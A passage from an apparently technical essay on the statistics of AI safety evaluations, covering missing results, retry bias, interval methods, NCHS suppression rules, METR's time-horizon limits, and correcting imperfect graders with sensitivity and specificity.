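The module also reports too little coverage as a failed gate, the same verdict a bad model gets. A total outage is stored as a row of zeros, and the database has no separate field for a coverage failure. The results page can derive the cause from the details of each question, but someone who reads only the verdict can't tell a bad model from a broken grader. "Withheld" would be a better label for runs with too little coverage.

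Software testers met this problem long before AI evaluation. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries random inputs to find a counterexample. Some rules apply only to certain inputs. For example, inserting a number in the right place in an ordered list should leave the list ordered, so the tool has to discard every unordered list it generates.

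The testing tool in *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) reported when too few inputs met a test's condition. It tried up to 1,000 candidates to find 100 valid cases. If it found only 64, it printed "Arguments exhausted after 64 tests" instead of "OK". The current version prints "Gave up!" and records this outcome separately from success and failure, so a program's check for success returns false.

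Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, raises an error when it can't find enough valid examples. Its developer described a plan in *The pain of randomized testing* (2015) to let users turn the error into a warning, but cautioned that a team's whole set of tests could then become useless without anyone knowing.

Hypothesis has a milder check for tests that discard many cases. Its *API Reference* describes the check as a warning that testing may be less rigorous than the user expects, and users can switch it off.

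Both tools report a counterexample no matter how many cases they discarded, because one counterexample is enough to refute the rule. Similarly, in a safety test, the 22 unsafe answers remain unsafe whatever happened to the other requests, so a tool that withholds a score should still publish the unsafe answers it found.

Reaching the required number of valid cases doesn't make them representative. When Claessen and Hughes looked at 100 valid cases for a rule that applies only to ordered lists, 81 were lists with one element or none. Every list that short is ordered, while longer random lists usually aren't. A safety tester who replaces each blocked request with a new one until 500 have labels will similarly end up with 500 requests that get past the filter. Claessen and Hughes preferred to generate ordered lists directly. The closest equivalent in a safety test is to get access to the model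 without the filter, or to use a grader that will read harmful text.

### Why the missing items are not a random sample

Leaving out the 60 missing requests would make the score less precise but would not bias it if they were a random sample of the 500. Missing requests are rarely a random sample in a safety test, because filters block harmful content and many graders are language models whose own safeguards can stop them from grading it.

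Blocks and grader failures may bias the score in opposite directions. A filter probably catches the most blatant requests, which the model might well have refused anyway, so leaving them out could make the model look worse than it is. A grader is more likely to fail to grade a page of detailed instructions than a polite refusal, and leaving those answers out makes the model look better. Not every grader follows this pattern. Menezes and colleagues used one that failed to grade the same two items whatever the answer contained.

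In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested defences against attacks on language models and separated the cases their grader judged from those where it abstained. If a tool merges the two, nobody can check whether the abstentions cluster among the unsafe answers.

Such clustering can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B each receive 500 requests, and A gives 50 unsafe answers while B gives 25. The grader declines to label 30 of A's unsafe answers, because they are very detailed, and 2 of B's. If the unlabeled answers are excluded, A's unsafe rate is 20 out of 470, or 4.3%, and B's is 23 out of 498, or 4.6%, so A ranks as safer despite giving twice as many unsafe answers.

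### Bounds for the model and for the product

Bounds avoid having to guess what the missing results would have been. If a run has N scheduled items, U unsafe labels and M missing results, then

lowest rate = U / N

highest rate = (U + M) / N.

For the 500-request run, these are the 4.4% and 16.4% already calculated. The bounds cover only the requests in the set.

Which results count as missing depends on the claim. In the example, the registered claim covers the provider's filter, so the 30 blocks count as safe results. That leaves 30 results missing and lowers the highest possible rate to 52/500, or 10.4%. The 20 unlabelled answers stay missing because the user would have received them. The ten timeouts should stay missing too, since a user can try again.

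If the claim is about the model itself, the blocked requests also count as missing, and the range remains 4.4% to 16.4%. A company that will use the model behind a different filter should use this range. The distinction also affects comparisons such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, where only some of the models run behind a filter.

The filter has to belong to the product. If the tester's own network blocked the 30 requests, they would be missing under either claim.

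Some services send a blocked request to a second model. Inspect can use this feature with Anthropic's API, so that Claude Opus 4.8 answers when Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request. The resulting label is valid for a product that includes the fallback, but it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have answered. Inspect records which model produced each response, and a tool that scores only one model should treat the other model's answers as missing.

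These bounds include a worst case that may be unlikely. A tester can judge this by calculating how bad the missing results would have to be to change a decision. For a buyer with a 10% limit, the run can contain at most 50 unsafe answers, which is 28 more than the grader found. Under the model claim, 28 of the 60 missing results (47%) would have to be unsafe to reach the limit. Under the product claim, it would take 28 of 30 (93%). The product claim's figure is much more reassuring, although its highest possible rate, 10.4%, is still just over the limit.

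### Coverage, width and retries

Requiring a minimum coverage is the simplest gate. The tool can calculate coverage without looking at any labels, so nobody can adjust it to suit the score, and the tool can stop a failing run early. But the coverage needed can depend on the decision. For example, 88% coverage is enough for the buyer with a 20% limit but not for the buyer with a 10% limit.

A maximum width limits the gap between the lowest and highest rates. That gap is M / N, which equals 1 minus the coverage, so a minimum coverage of 90% and a maximum width of 10 points are the same gate. They differ only if the tester calculates coverage without regard to the claim. The example run has 440 labels and would fail a 90% minimum on labels alone, but its bounds under the product claim are only 6 points wide. Width is the better choice when the tester doesn't know the readers' limits, but if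 a limit is known, checking whether the bounds cross it is more useful.

Either gate should apply to each harm category as well as to the whole run. If all 30 blocks fell in a category of 50 requests, that category's bounds under the model claim would be at least 60 points wide, even though coverage for the whole run would still be 88%.

Both gates can fail if the tester retries missing items. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers half the time, and half of the unsafe answers time out because detailed instructions take longer to write than a refusal. The tester sends 64 similar requests and retries the timeouts twice.

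| Attempt | Sent | Safe | Unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Final result** | **64** | **42** | **21** | **1** |

Coverage is now 98%, and the bounds run from 32.8% to 34.4%, but the true rate is 50%. Each retry gave the model another chance to produce a refusal, which the tool could record. The first attempts alone give bounds of 25% to 50%, which are wide but include the true rate.

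UK AISI warns that retries can shift results in this way and advises testers to compare retried items with the rest. That comparison is worthwhile, but it would miss the problem here because the proportion of labelled answers that are unsafe is one third at every attempt. Limiting retries reduces the bias but does not remove it. The tool should also keep every attempt and calculate the bounds from the first one, unless the failure clearly had nothing to do with the answer, such as a connection that dropped before the request reached the model.

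When only the grader failed, the tool should grade the stored answer again. Inspect's retry_on_error reruns the whole item, so the tested model generates a new answer, and it doesn't retry unscored items because they don't count as errors.

A fault that affects many answers may justify rerunning the whole test. Menezes and colleagues found that a shared length limit had cut off up to 32% of answers. They doubled the limit and regenerated all five models' answers, so no model got extra attempts at only the items that had gone wrong.

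## Withholding scores that are too imprecise or beyond the test's range

Even if the grader had labelled every answer in the 500-request run, some scores could still be too uncertain to use. A harm category may contain too few requests, or the requests may be so easy to refuse that they can't distinguish one careful model from another. Statistical agencies face a similar problem when a survey big enough to describe a whole country includes only a few dozen people from one group. The US agency for health statistics leaves many estimates from such small samples out of its tables and has published the rule it uses.

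### The US rule for health statistics

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) reports percentages such as the share of children with high blood pressure. Many of its reports have no space for a margin of error next to each number, so it needs an automatic way to decide which numbers to print. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out a rule that starts from a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true percentage in 95% of repeated samples.

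The rule uses both the absolute width of this interval, which is the upper limit minus the lower limit, and the relative width, which is the absolute width divided by the estimate. If an estimate of 10% has an interval from 6% to 16%, the absolute width is 10 percentage points and the relative width is 100%.

| Estimate | What NCHS does |
|---|---|
| Sample size or effective sample size below 30 | Suppresses it |
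| Absolute width of 30 points or more | Suppresses it |
| Absolute width between 5 and 30 points, relative width above 130% | Suppresses it |
| Absolute width between 5 and 30 points, relative width of 130% or less | Prints it |
| Absolute width of 5 points or less | Prints it |
| Meets the criteria above, but with no events at all or an event in every case | Sends it to a reviewer |
| Meets the criteria above, but with fewer than 8 degrees of freedom | Sends it to a reviewer |

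(The effective sample size and the degrees of freedom matter when cases in the sample resemble each other, as related test requests do.)

NCHS calls the last two outcomes "flagging", but the flag is for an agency official, who decides whether to publish the estimate. For a large report, the agency may skip this review and suppress every flagged estimate. When it suppresses an estimate, it gives the reason in a footnote. In the tables of *Health, United States*, the CDC, NCHS's parent agency, prints an asterisk in place of each suppressed number.

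NCHS surveys used to rely on the relative standard error, also known as the coefficient of variation. This is the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, divided by the estimate. Under a common version of the old rule, the agency suppressed an estimate or marked it as unreliable if its relative standard error was above 30%. Under the usual approximation, that corresponds to a relative width of about 118%, close to the present limit of 130%. The more important change was that the agency began to use the absolute width as well.

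Parker and colleagues show why it was needed. Among 460 non-Hispanic white children in one survey, an estimated 0.5% had elevated blood pressure. The relative standard error was 58%, far above the old limit, simply because it is the standard error divided by the estimate, and 0.5% is a small number. Yet the interval ran only from 0.1% to 1.6%, which is precise enough for most purposes, and the estimate passes the current rule.

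A safety tool that judged scores by their coefficient of variation would have the same problem, because safer models have lower unsafe rates and so would need more graded answers before their scores could be published. Getting the coefficient below 30% takes about 210 graded answers for a model with a 5% unsafe rate and 1,100 for a model with a 1% rate. The current NCHS rule would allow a 1% rate to be published from 2 unsafe answers out of 200, because the confidence interval is only about 3.4 points wide.

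NCHS applies these standards only to estimates that already meet its confidentiality requirements, which address a separate problem. An agency might withhold an exact count of two deaths in a small town because neighbours could work out who died, and greater precision would not make that count publishable. A safety tester may also want to keep a result secret, for example to avoid revealing which attack works best. The tool should record secrecy separately from imprecision, because otherwise readers may mistake a secret result for an unreliable one.

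### The same 5% from 440 answers and from 40

The NCHS rule uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, the formula for the number of events in a fixed number of independent trials. For 22 unsafe answers out of 440, or 5.0%, the interval runs from 3.2% to 7.5%. That width of 4.3 percentage points is narrow enough that the agency would publish the score.

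Suppose one harm category in the same run has 40 graded answers, of which 2 are unsafe. The rate is again 5.0%, but the interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%. The agency would suppress this rate because the interval is about 16 points wide, more than three times the estimate. A category with a 5% rate needs a little over 200 graded answers to pass, so a tester who wants to publish ten such categories would need more than 2,000 requests rather than 500.

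The rule can pass a safe rate while failing the matching unsafe rate. "5% unsafe" and "95% safe" describe the same 40 answers, and both intervals are 16 points wide. But 16 is only 17% of 95, so the "safe" version passes. When only one of the two percentages passes, NCHS prints it with a footnote that the other may be unreliable, because suppressing both could hide important information. In a safety report, this would let a developer publish a reassuring "95% safe" even though "5% unsafe" had failed the rule. The tool should apply the rule to the unsafe rate, whichever rate it displays.

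The relative limit also affects good and bad models differently. If a model gives 36 unsafe answers out of 40, the interval is 21 points wide, but that is small relative to 90%, so the agency would print the score. In a table of small categories, many of the best results would therefore be left blank, and a reader could mistake them for bad ones. Withholding them is defensible because 40 requests are enough to show that a model is terrible but not that it is excellent.

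One way to fill the blanks is to combine groups or years, which Parker and colleagues suggest agencies consider when planning their tables. A safety tester can likewise merge harm categories, provided the plan names the categories before the run. However, an acceptable average across merged categories can hide a poor result on one kind of harm.

A score can pass the rule and still be unsound. Parker and colleagues warn that the rule does not account for measurement error or the effect of people who did not respond. In the 500-request run, a cautious tester also has to combine sampling error with the bounds for the 60 missing results. Under the model claim, this widens the range from 4.4%–16.4% to between 2.8% and about 20%, which leaves almost no margin for the buyer whose limit is 20%.

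### Small samples and zero failures

Evaluators of language models have only recently begun to argue about how to calculate such intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that question-and-answer tests still largely lacked error bars and proposed calculating them with the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so a tester can use the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval.

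This works well for large tests but can go badly wrong in small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which intervals that should have captured the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It recommends Wilson intervals, which adjust the formula for small samples, or Bayesian ones. The three methods compare as follows for the example:

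| Unsafe answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 440 | 3.0% to 7.0% | 3.3% to 7.5% | 3.2% to 7.5% |
| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 440 answers, but with 40, the normal approximation includes impossible negative rates and understates the risk by putting the upper limit about 5 points too low. Clopper-Pearson is the most cautious of the three methods, because its intervals usually contain the true value more than 95% of the time. That caution seems good for a gate, though a tool using Wilson intervals would reach the same decision in most cases.

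The approximation fails completely when a model gives no unsafe answers. The standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if 40 requests had proved that the model never fails. The correct bound comes from the formula behind Zhu and Chang's 13.9% limit on false admissions. After n independent requests with no unsafe answers, the upper bound on the unsafe rate at 95% confidence is

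p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Forty clean answers therefore show only that the rate is probably below 7.2%, and 440 show that it is probably below 0.7%. (The 8.8% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while this bound puts all 5% at the top.) To support a claim of less than one unsafe answer in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 requests with no failures.

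NCHS sets no minimum number of events, since finding none can be important information about a rare condition. An estimate of zero must first meet the width limits. Its relative width has no finite value, so in practice its absolute width must be 5 points or less, which takes at least 72 cases. A reviewer then confirms that the estimate and its interval are valid. A safety tool should adopt both the limit and the review. A perfect score may mean that the model is careful, but a broken scorer can also produce one, as happened in *Safety Under Scaffolding* when a formatting step was missing.

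### Related requests

All these calculations assume independent requests, which test writers rarely produce. They often write one scenario and vary the wording, the chemical or the target company. If the model refuses the first version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten separate scenarios.

Survey statisticians deal with this through the effective sample size, which is the actual sample size divided by a "design effect". For groups of equal size, the design effect is

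1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of requests in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 440 graded answers come from 44 scenarios with ten versions each, and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 440 answers are worth about 119 independent ones. The interval for the 5.0% now runs from about 2% to 11%, its relative width is around 175%, and the overall score fails the NCHS rule. Any correlation above about 0.13 would have been enough.

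A tester with very few groups also can't estimate the correlation well, which is why there is a limit on degrees of freedom. In most NCHS surveys, the degrees of freedom are the number of primary sampling units (the groups the agency samples first) minus the number of strata (the divisions of the population it samples from). With fewer than eight degrees of freedom, the estimated variance itself has a relative error of at least 50%. A test with six scenarios would have five degrees of freedom, so it would go to a reviewer no matter how many versions of each scenario it contained.

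When no case has the condition, NCHS uses the actual sample size, because the usual way of estimating the effective size no longer works. This is too generous for a safety test. If a model refuses all 440 requests, the bound is 0.7% if the results are independent, but 6.6% if the ten versions of each scenario always get the same result, since the test then contains only 44 independent observations. Resampling doesn't help either, because every sample drawn from 440 safe answers contains only safe answers. A tester with no estimate of the correlation from other models should publish the bound for 44.

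Repeated attempts at the same item can overlap even more than similar items do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and runs each one several times on every task. If the runs had been independent, with success rates that followed the kind of statistical model METR uses, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Their own statistical model therefore gives less weight to tasks with many runs.

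To rank two models, a tool has to compare them request by request, because testing both on the same requests can make the result more precise. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 22 of the 440 requests and model B to 34. Their separate intervals overlap, from 3.2% to 7.5% for A and from 5.4% to 10.6% for B, so a tool that used only the overlap would not rank them. But suppose B failed on the same 22 requests as A and on 12 more. All 12 disagreements then favour A. If the models were equally safe, a result this one-sided would happen about once in 2,000 comparisons (treating the 12 requests as independent). If the models had only five failures in common, A alone would fail on 17 requests and B alone on 29, a difference that could easily be chance.

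### METR's 16-hour notice

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows what happens when models become too capable for a test. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." This problem comes from the tasks, whereas the difficulty in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came from the model's behaviour during the test.

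The problem was already visible in early March, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

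The suite contained 228 tasks, but most of them could not help estimate the task length at which Opus 4.6's success rate would fall to 50%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take a person up to 4 minutes. Since it did almost as well on tasks of up to an hour, those 82 results add almost nothing to that estimate. A safety test made mostly of blatant requests has the same weakness. If every serious model refuses the same 450 of its 500 requests, only the other 50 can rank the models.

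Easy tasks can even distort the result. METR fits a curve on which success becomes almost certain as tasks get very short. If a model fails a few trivial tasks, the curve flattens, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

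Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Limiting every task to 8 hours lowered the estimates for recent models by 10 to 15%. METR concluded that task selection was the largest source of uncertainty and that most reasonable choices gave results within the published interval. That gives some support to the interval but not to the specific estimate of 12 hours.

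A wide interval and a test that has run out of range are different problems, though Opus 4.6's result had both. More independent items of the same kind will narrow an interval, but METR needed longer tasks to extend the range. None of its tasks took more than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours came from extending the curve beyond the data. One reason to distrust such an extension is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the suite, but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks might not follow the main pattern either.

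The notice about the 16-hour limit also doesn't cover Opus 4.6, because the model's estimate of 12 hours is below the limit, although most of its interval is above. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, apparently from METR's staff, accepted that the model's real horizon was beyond what the suite could accurately measure. A range gate should therefore check both ends of the interval as well as the estimate. If the upper end is out of range but the lower end is not, the tool can still publish the lower end. For example, a regulator whose threshold is 4 hours can use a result of "probably more than 5 hours".

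### After the ceiling

In November 2026, METR extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

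So an out-of-range score can be repaired, but the repair is expensive and may not last. Newsroom America notes that, on METR's original plot, the length of tasks the leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, models would reach the limit of a suite that could measure twice the current best horizon in four months, and the limit of one that could measure four times that horizon in about eight. A tool therefore has to check the range again for each new model.

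The open-ended tasks also bring back the need for judgment in scoring, which the older suite largely avoided. A program could check the answers to METR's software tasks, but somebody has to judge whether an evaluation design is useful. Similarly, a tester who writes subtler harmful requests to separate the best models will often get answers that are harder to label.

Some claims hold even when the individual scores are too uncertain to report. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if, for instance, METR gave its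 harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data don't show whether it did. But on this evidence METR had better grounds for publishing the trend than any one model's horizon.

Comparisons between models are an intermediate case, because every model attempts the same tasks and part of the error is common to all of them. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that the error bars for comparisons are somewhat smaller, but still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

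Whether a safety score is out of range depends on the claim it is used to support. If two models both refuse all 440 requests, a tester can report that each fails to refuse less than 0.7% of requests like these, assuming the requests are independent, but not that the models are equally safe, because harder requests might separate them. The test that Gautam and colleagues used, with copies whose refusals had been disabled, would not reveal this problem, because it shows only that a tool can distinguish an ordinary model from a very bad one. To check the top of the range, a tester needs two good models that are known to differ, for example because one resists attacks that succeed against the other.

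### Cut-offs and intervals

Many statisticians would object to all these cut-offs. An interval already shows how uncertain a score is, and readers can decide whether the score is precise enough. A fixed rule takes that choice away and treats nearly identical results differently. The NCHS rule would narrowly suppress a score based on 10 unsafe answers out of 200, which has a relative interval width of just under 132%, but would allow one based on 11 out of 220.

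The rule can also hide a useful result. The category with 2 unsafe answers out of 40 has an upper limit of 16.9%. The buyer with a 20% limit could accept the model on that category even after allowing for sampling error, but the table shows only an asterisk.

NCHS partly agrees. Parker and colleagues advise giving confidence intervals whenever there is space, and the agency can print an estimate that fails the rule if an analyst justifies doing so and a footnote marks the estimate as unreliable. The automatic rule is mainly for large reports in which nobody can examine each number and the intervals don't fit. The case for such a rule is weaker for a safety tool, since a web page has room for an interval.

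The usual reply is that people ignore intervals and remember the central estimate. Reactions to METR's chart offer some support for this. Newsroom America reports that, in *MIT Technology Review*'s view, people often misread the original plot because its measures are complex. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff as saying that "people are reading too much into the graph". Cotra, who knew the interval for Opus 4.6 well, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but few leaderboard readers know the test as well as she does.

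This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one complaint in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* was that the chart hid its wide intervals, and readers can't be blamed for ignoring intervals they weren't shown. The misreadings are also at least as much about what a time horizon means as about how precise it is, and an interval would not correct misunderstandings of its meaning. Nobody in this debate has tested whether buyers choose better when they see a score with a wide interval or no score.

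Until someone does, it is sensible to base the decision on the format. Where the tool can show an interval as prominently as a score, it should publish only the interval for an imprecise category, such as "0.6% to 16.9%" instead of "5%". In a ranking or catalogue with room for one number, it should withhold the score. Neither format should use an interval for a result beyond the test's range, because the end of the interval that matters most depends on a curve or an assumption that the test did not check.

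## Checking the grader and letting it abstain

The intervals for the 500-request run assume that the grader labelled all 440 answers correctly. In practice, a grader misses some unsafe answers and labels some safe ones unsafe. These false alarms matter most when the tested model is careful, because it gives hundreds of safe answers and few unsafe ones. Even a low error rate on the safe answers can then account for most of the "unsafe" labels.

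### Correcting the 5.0%

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their solution also works for graders. A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe. Its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe, so its false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The "unsafe" labels are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

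observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when the denominator is zero. The test then gives a positive result equally often for cases and non-cases, so its results can't help distinguish them.

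Suppose the grader in the example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%, which means about 11 of the 440 answers are unsafe. The grader catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 13 of the 429 safe answers. More than half of its 22 "unsafe" labels are wrong, even though it labels 97% of safe answers correctly.

| Specificity | Corrected unsafe rate (sensitivity 0.80) |
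|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.93 | Below zero |

At a specificity of 0.95, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would also score 5.0%, from false alarms alone. Sensitivity matters much less at this level. Lowering it by ten points, to 0.70, raises the corrected rate only from 2.6% to 3.0%, while lowering specificity by one point cuts the 2.6% in half.

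### How many safe answers the check needs

To measure specificity, people have to label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the grader's. If the sample contains 100 safe answers and the grader gets 97 of them right, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from 91.5% to 99.4%. The corrected unsafe rate is 5.5% at the upper end of that interval and below zero at the lower end, so a check of this size can't show whether the score is about right or comes entirely from safe answers graded as unsafe.

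Even if the grader raised no false alarms on the 100 safe answers, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, and the corrected score could be anywhere from 2.7% to 6.3%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this uncertainty with the sampling error of the run itself. If p is the observed rate from n graded answers, t the corrected rate, and the check contains m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe answers, then the variance of t is approximately

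[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)².

In the example, where the check uses 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, their method gives an interval from 0% to about 7%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the safe answers and hardly any from the unsafe ones, so an even split wastes labels. Their rule for dividing the labels would use about seven safe answers for every unsafe one.

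Given these figures, a reasonable rule is for the tool to publish a corrected score only if the upper limit of the interval for the false-alarm rate is below the observed unsafe rate. Otherwise, false alarms could explain the entire score. A grader with a 3% false-alarm rate must be tested on about 500 safe answers to pass at an observed rate of 5.0%, since 15 false alarms in 500 give an upper limit of 4.9%. At an observed rate of 1%, passing requires about 370 safe answers with no false alarms.

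A run that fails this gate may still be useful to someone with a fixed limit. The buyer with a 10% limit could accept the model if its interval were 0% to 7% and no results were missing. The tool can publish that interval as a bounded result.

However, a check with 500 safe answers takes more human work than grading the 440 answers by hand. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to grade answers directly with using them to check a grader, and found that checking gives a more precise result only if the grader is already good. By their formula, at a true rate of 5%, the grader's sensitivity and specificity must both be about 96%, even with an unlimited supply of machine-graded answers. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.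 So for a safety test of ordinary size, checking a grader is worth the effort mainly when one check can be used for many runs.

### When one check serves several models

Reusing a check is sound if the grader's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is really safe, not on which model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can go wrong when this assumption fails.

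Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared check widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than chance. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any difference in how the grader scores the two models.

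Another method, PPI++, starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the grader's labels only to make the estimate more precise. It correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the lead to about 15 points. Fiedler advises testers to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and to weaken their claims when these look poor.

Safety graders seem to share the weakness found with exam questions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety graders with human labels and found that their accuracy could fall close to chance on answers unlike those used to validate them, such as answers from other models or new attacks. Much of the apparent success of some attacks came from graders marking harmless answers as harmful. A tool should therefore take part of the checking sample from each tested model and each type of attack, although this loses much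 of the work saved by sharing one check.

The tool should also take counts rather than rates as input. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader on 270 answers and reported a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. But both figures are shares of all 270 answers. The 9.6%, for example, is the 26 unsafe answers the grader missed divided by 270, rather than by the number of unsafe answers. The other published figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and raised false alarms on about 13% of the safe ones. Putting the published 3.7% into the formula would therefore correct for less than a third of the false alarms.

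The correction can be useless when it relies on very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to study peer reviews and set negative results to zero. A safety tool should withhold the corrected score in such cases instead of reporting a perfect score of zero.

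An observed rate of zero needs checking too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the grader found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't recover defects from a grader that reports none, so people need to read a sample of the answers labelled "safe".

### Graders that define "unsafe" differently

Sensitivity and specificity only make sense if each answer has an agreed correct label, and safety benchmarks often differ on what that label should be.

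*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the grading methods from all five. A grading method here means the grader model together with its instructions and scale. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five methods graded the same answers. Of the 25 combinations, only five were the benchmarks as released.

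On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the average unsafe rate was 97% with the benchmark's own grading method, 45% with StrongREJECT's, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. Across the whole study, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the grading method changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. The grading method had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the comparison as only suggestive because their sample was small.

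Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "unsafe" rather than from grading errors. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any real answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful detail. An explanation of how criminals use data breaches could therefore be unsafe under the first definition and safe under the second. The people who check a grader have to follow the same written definition as the grader. Otherwise, its apparent specificity will partly reflect disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

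The combination used affected some models' rankings more than others. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models if the ForbiddenQuestions method, which rated nearly everything unsafe, was left out. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but not on privacy, where it was 0.29.

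Other evidence is more encouraging. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had two strong graders, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the same 15,822 answers from a Bengali safety test. They labeled 53.6% and 50.0% of the answers unsafe, and ranked the tested models almost identically. Changing only the grader model may therefore do little harm when both models are strong. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the instructions and scale as well as the grader model, and one of their five methods used a much older model, ChatGLM2-6B. Still, two graders can make the same mistakes, and a 3.6-point gap that hardly matters at 50% would be most of a 5% score.

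A grader's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models were generally poor at finding safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at finding explicit harms such as violence. A grader that passes an overall check may fail in one category, so the tool should apply the gate to every category score it publishes.

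### Discarding prompts with inconsistent labels

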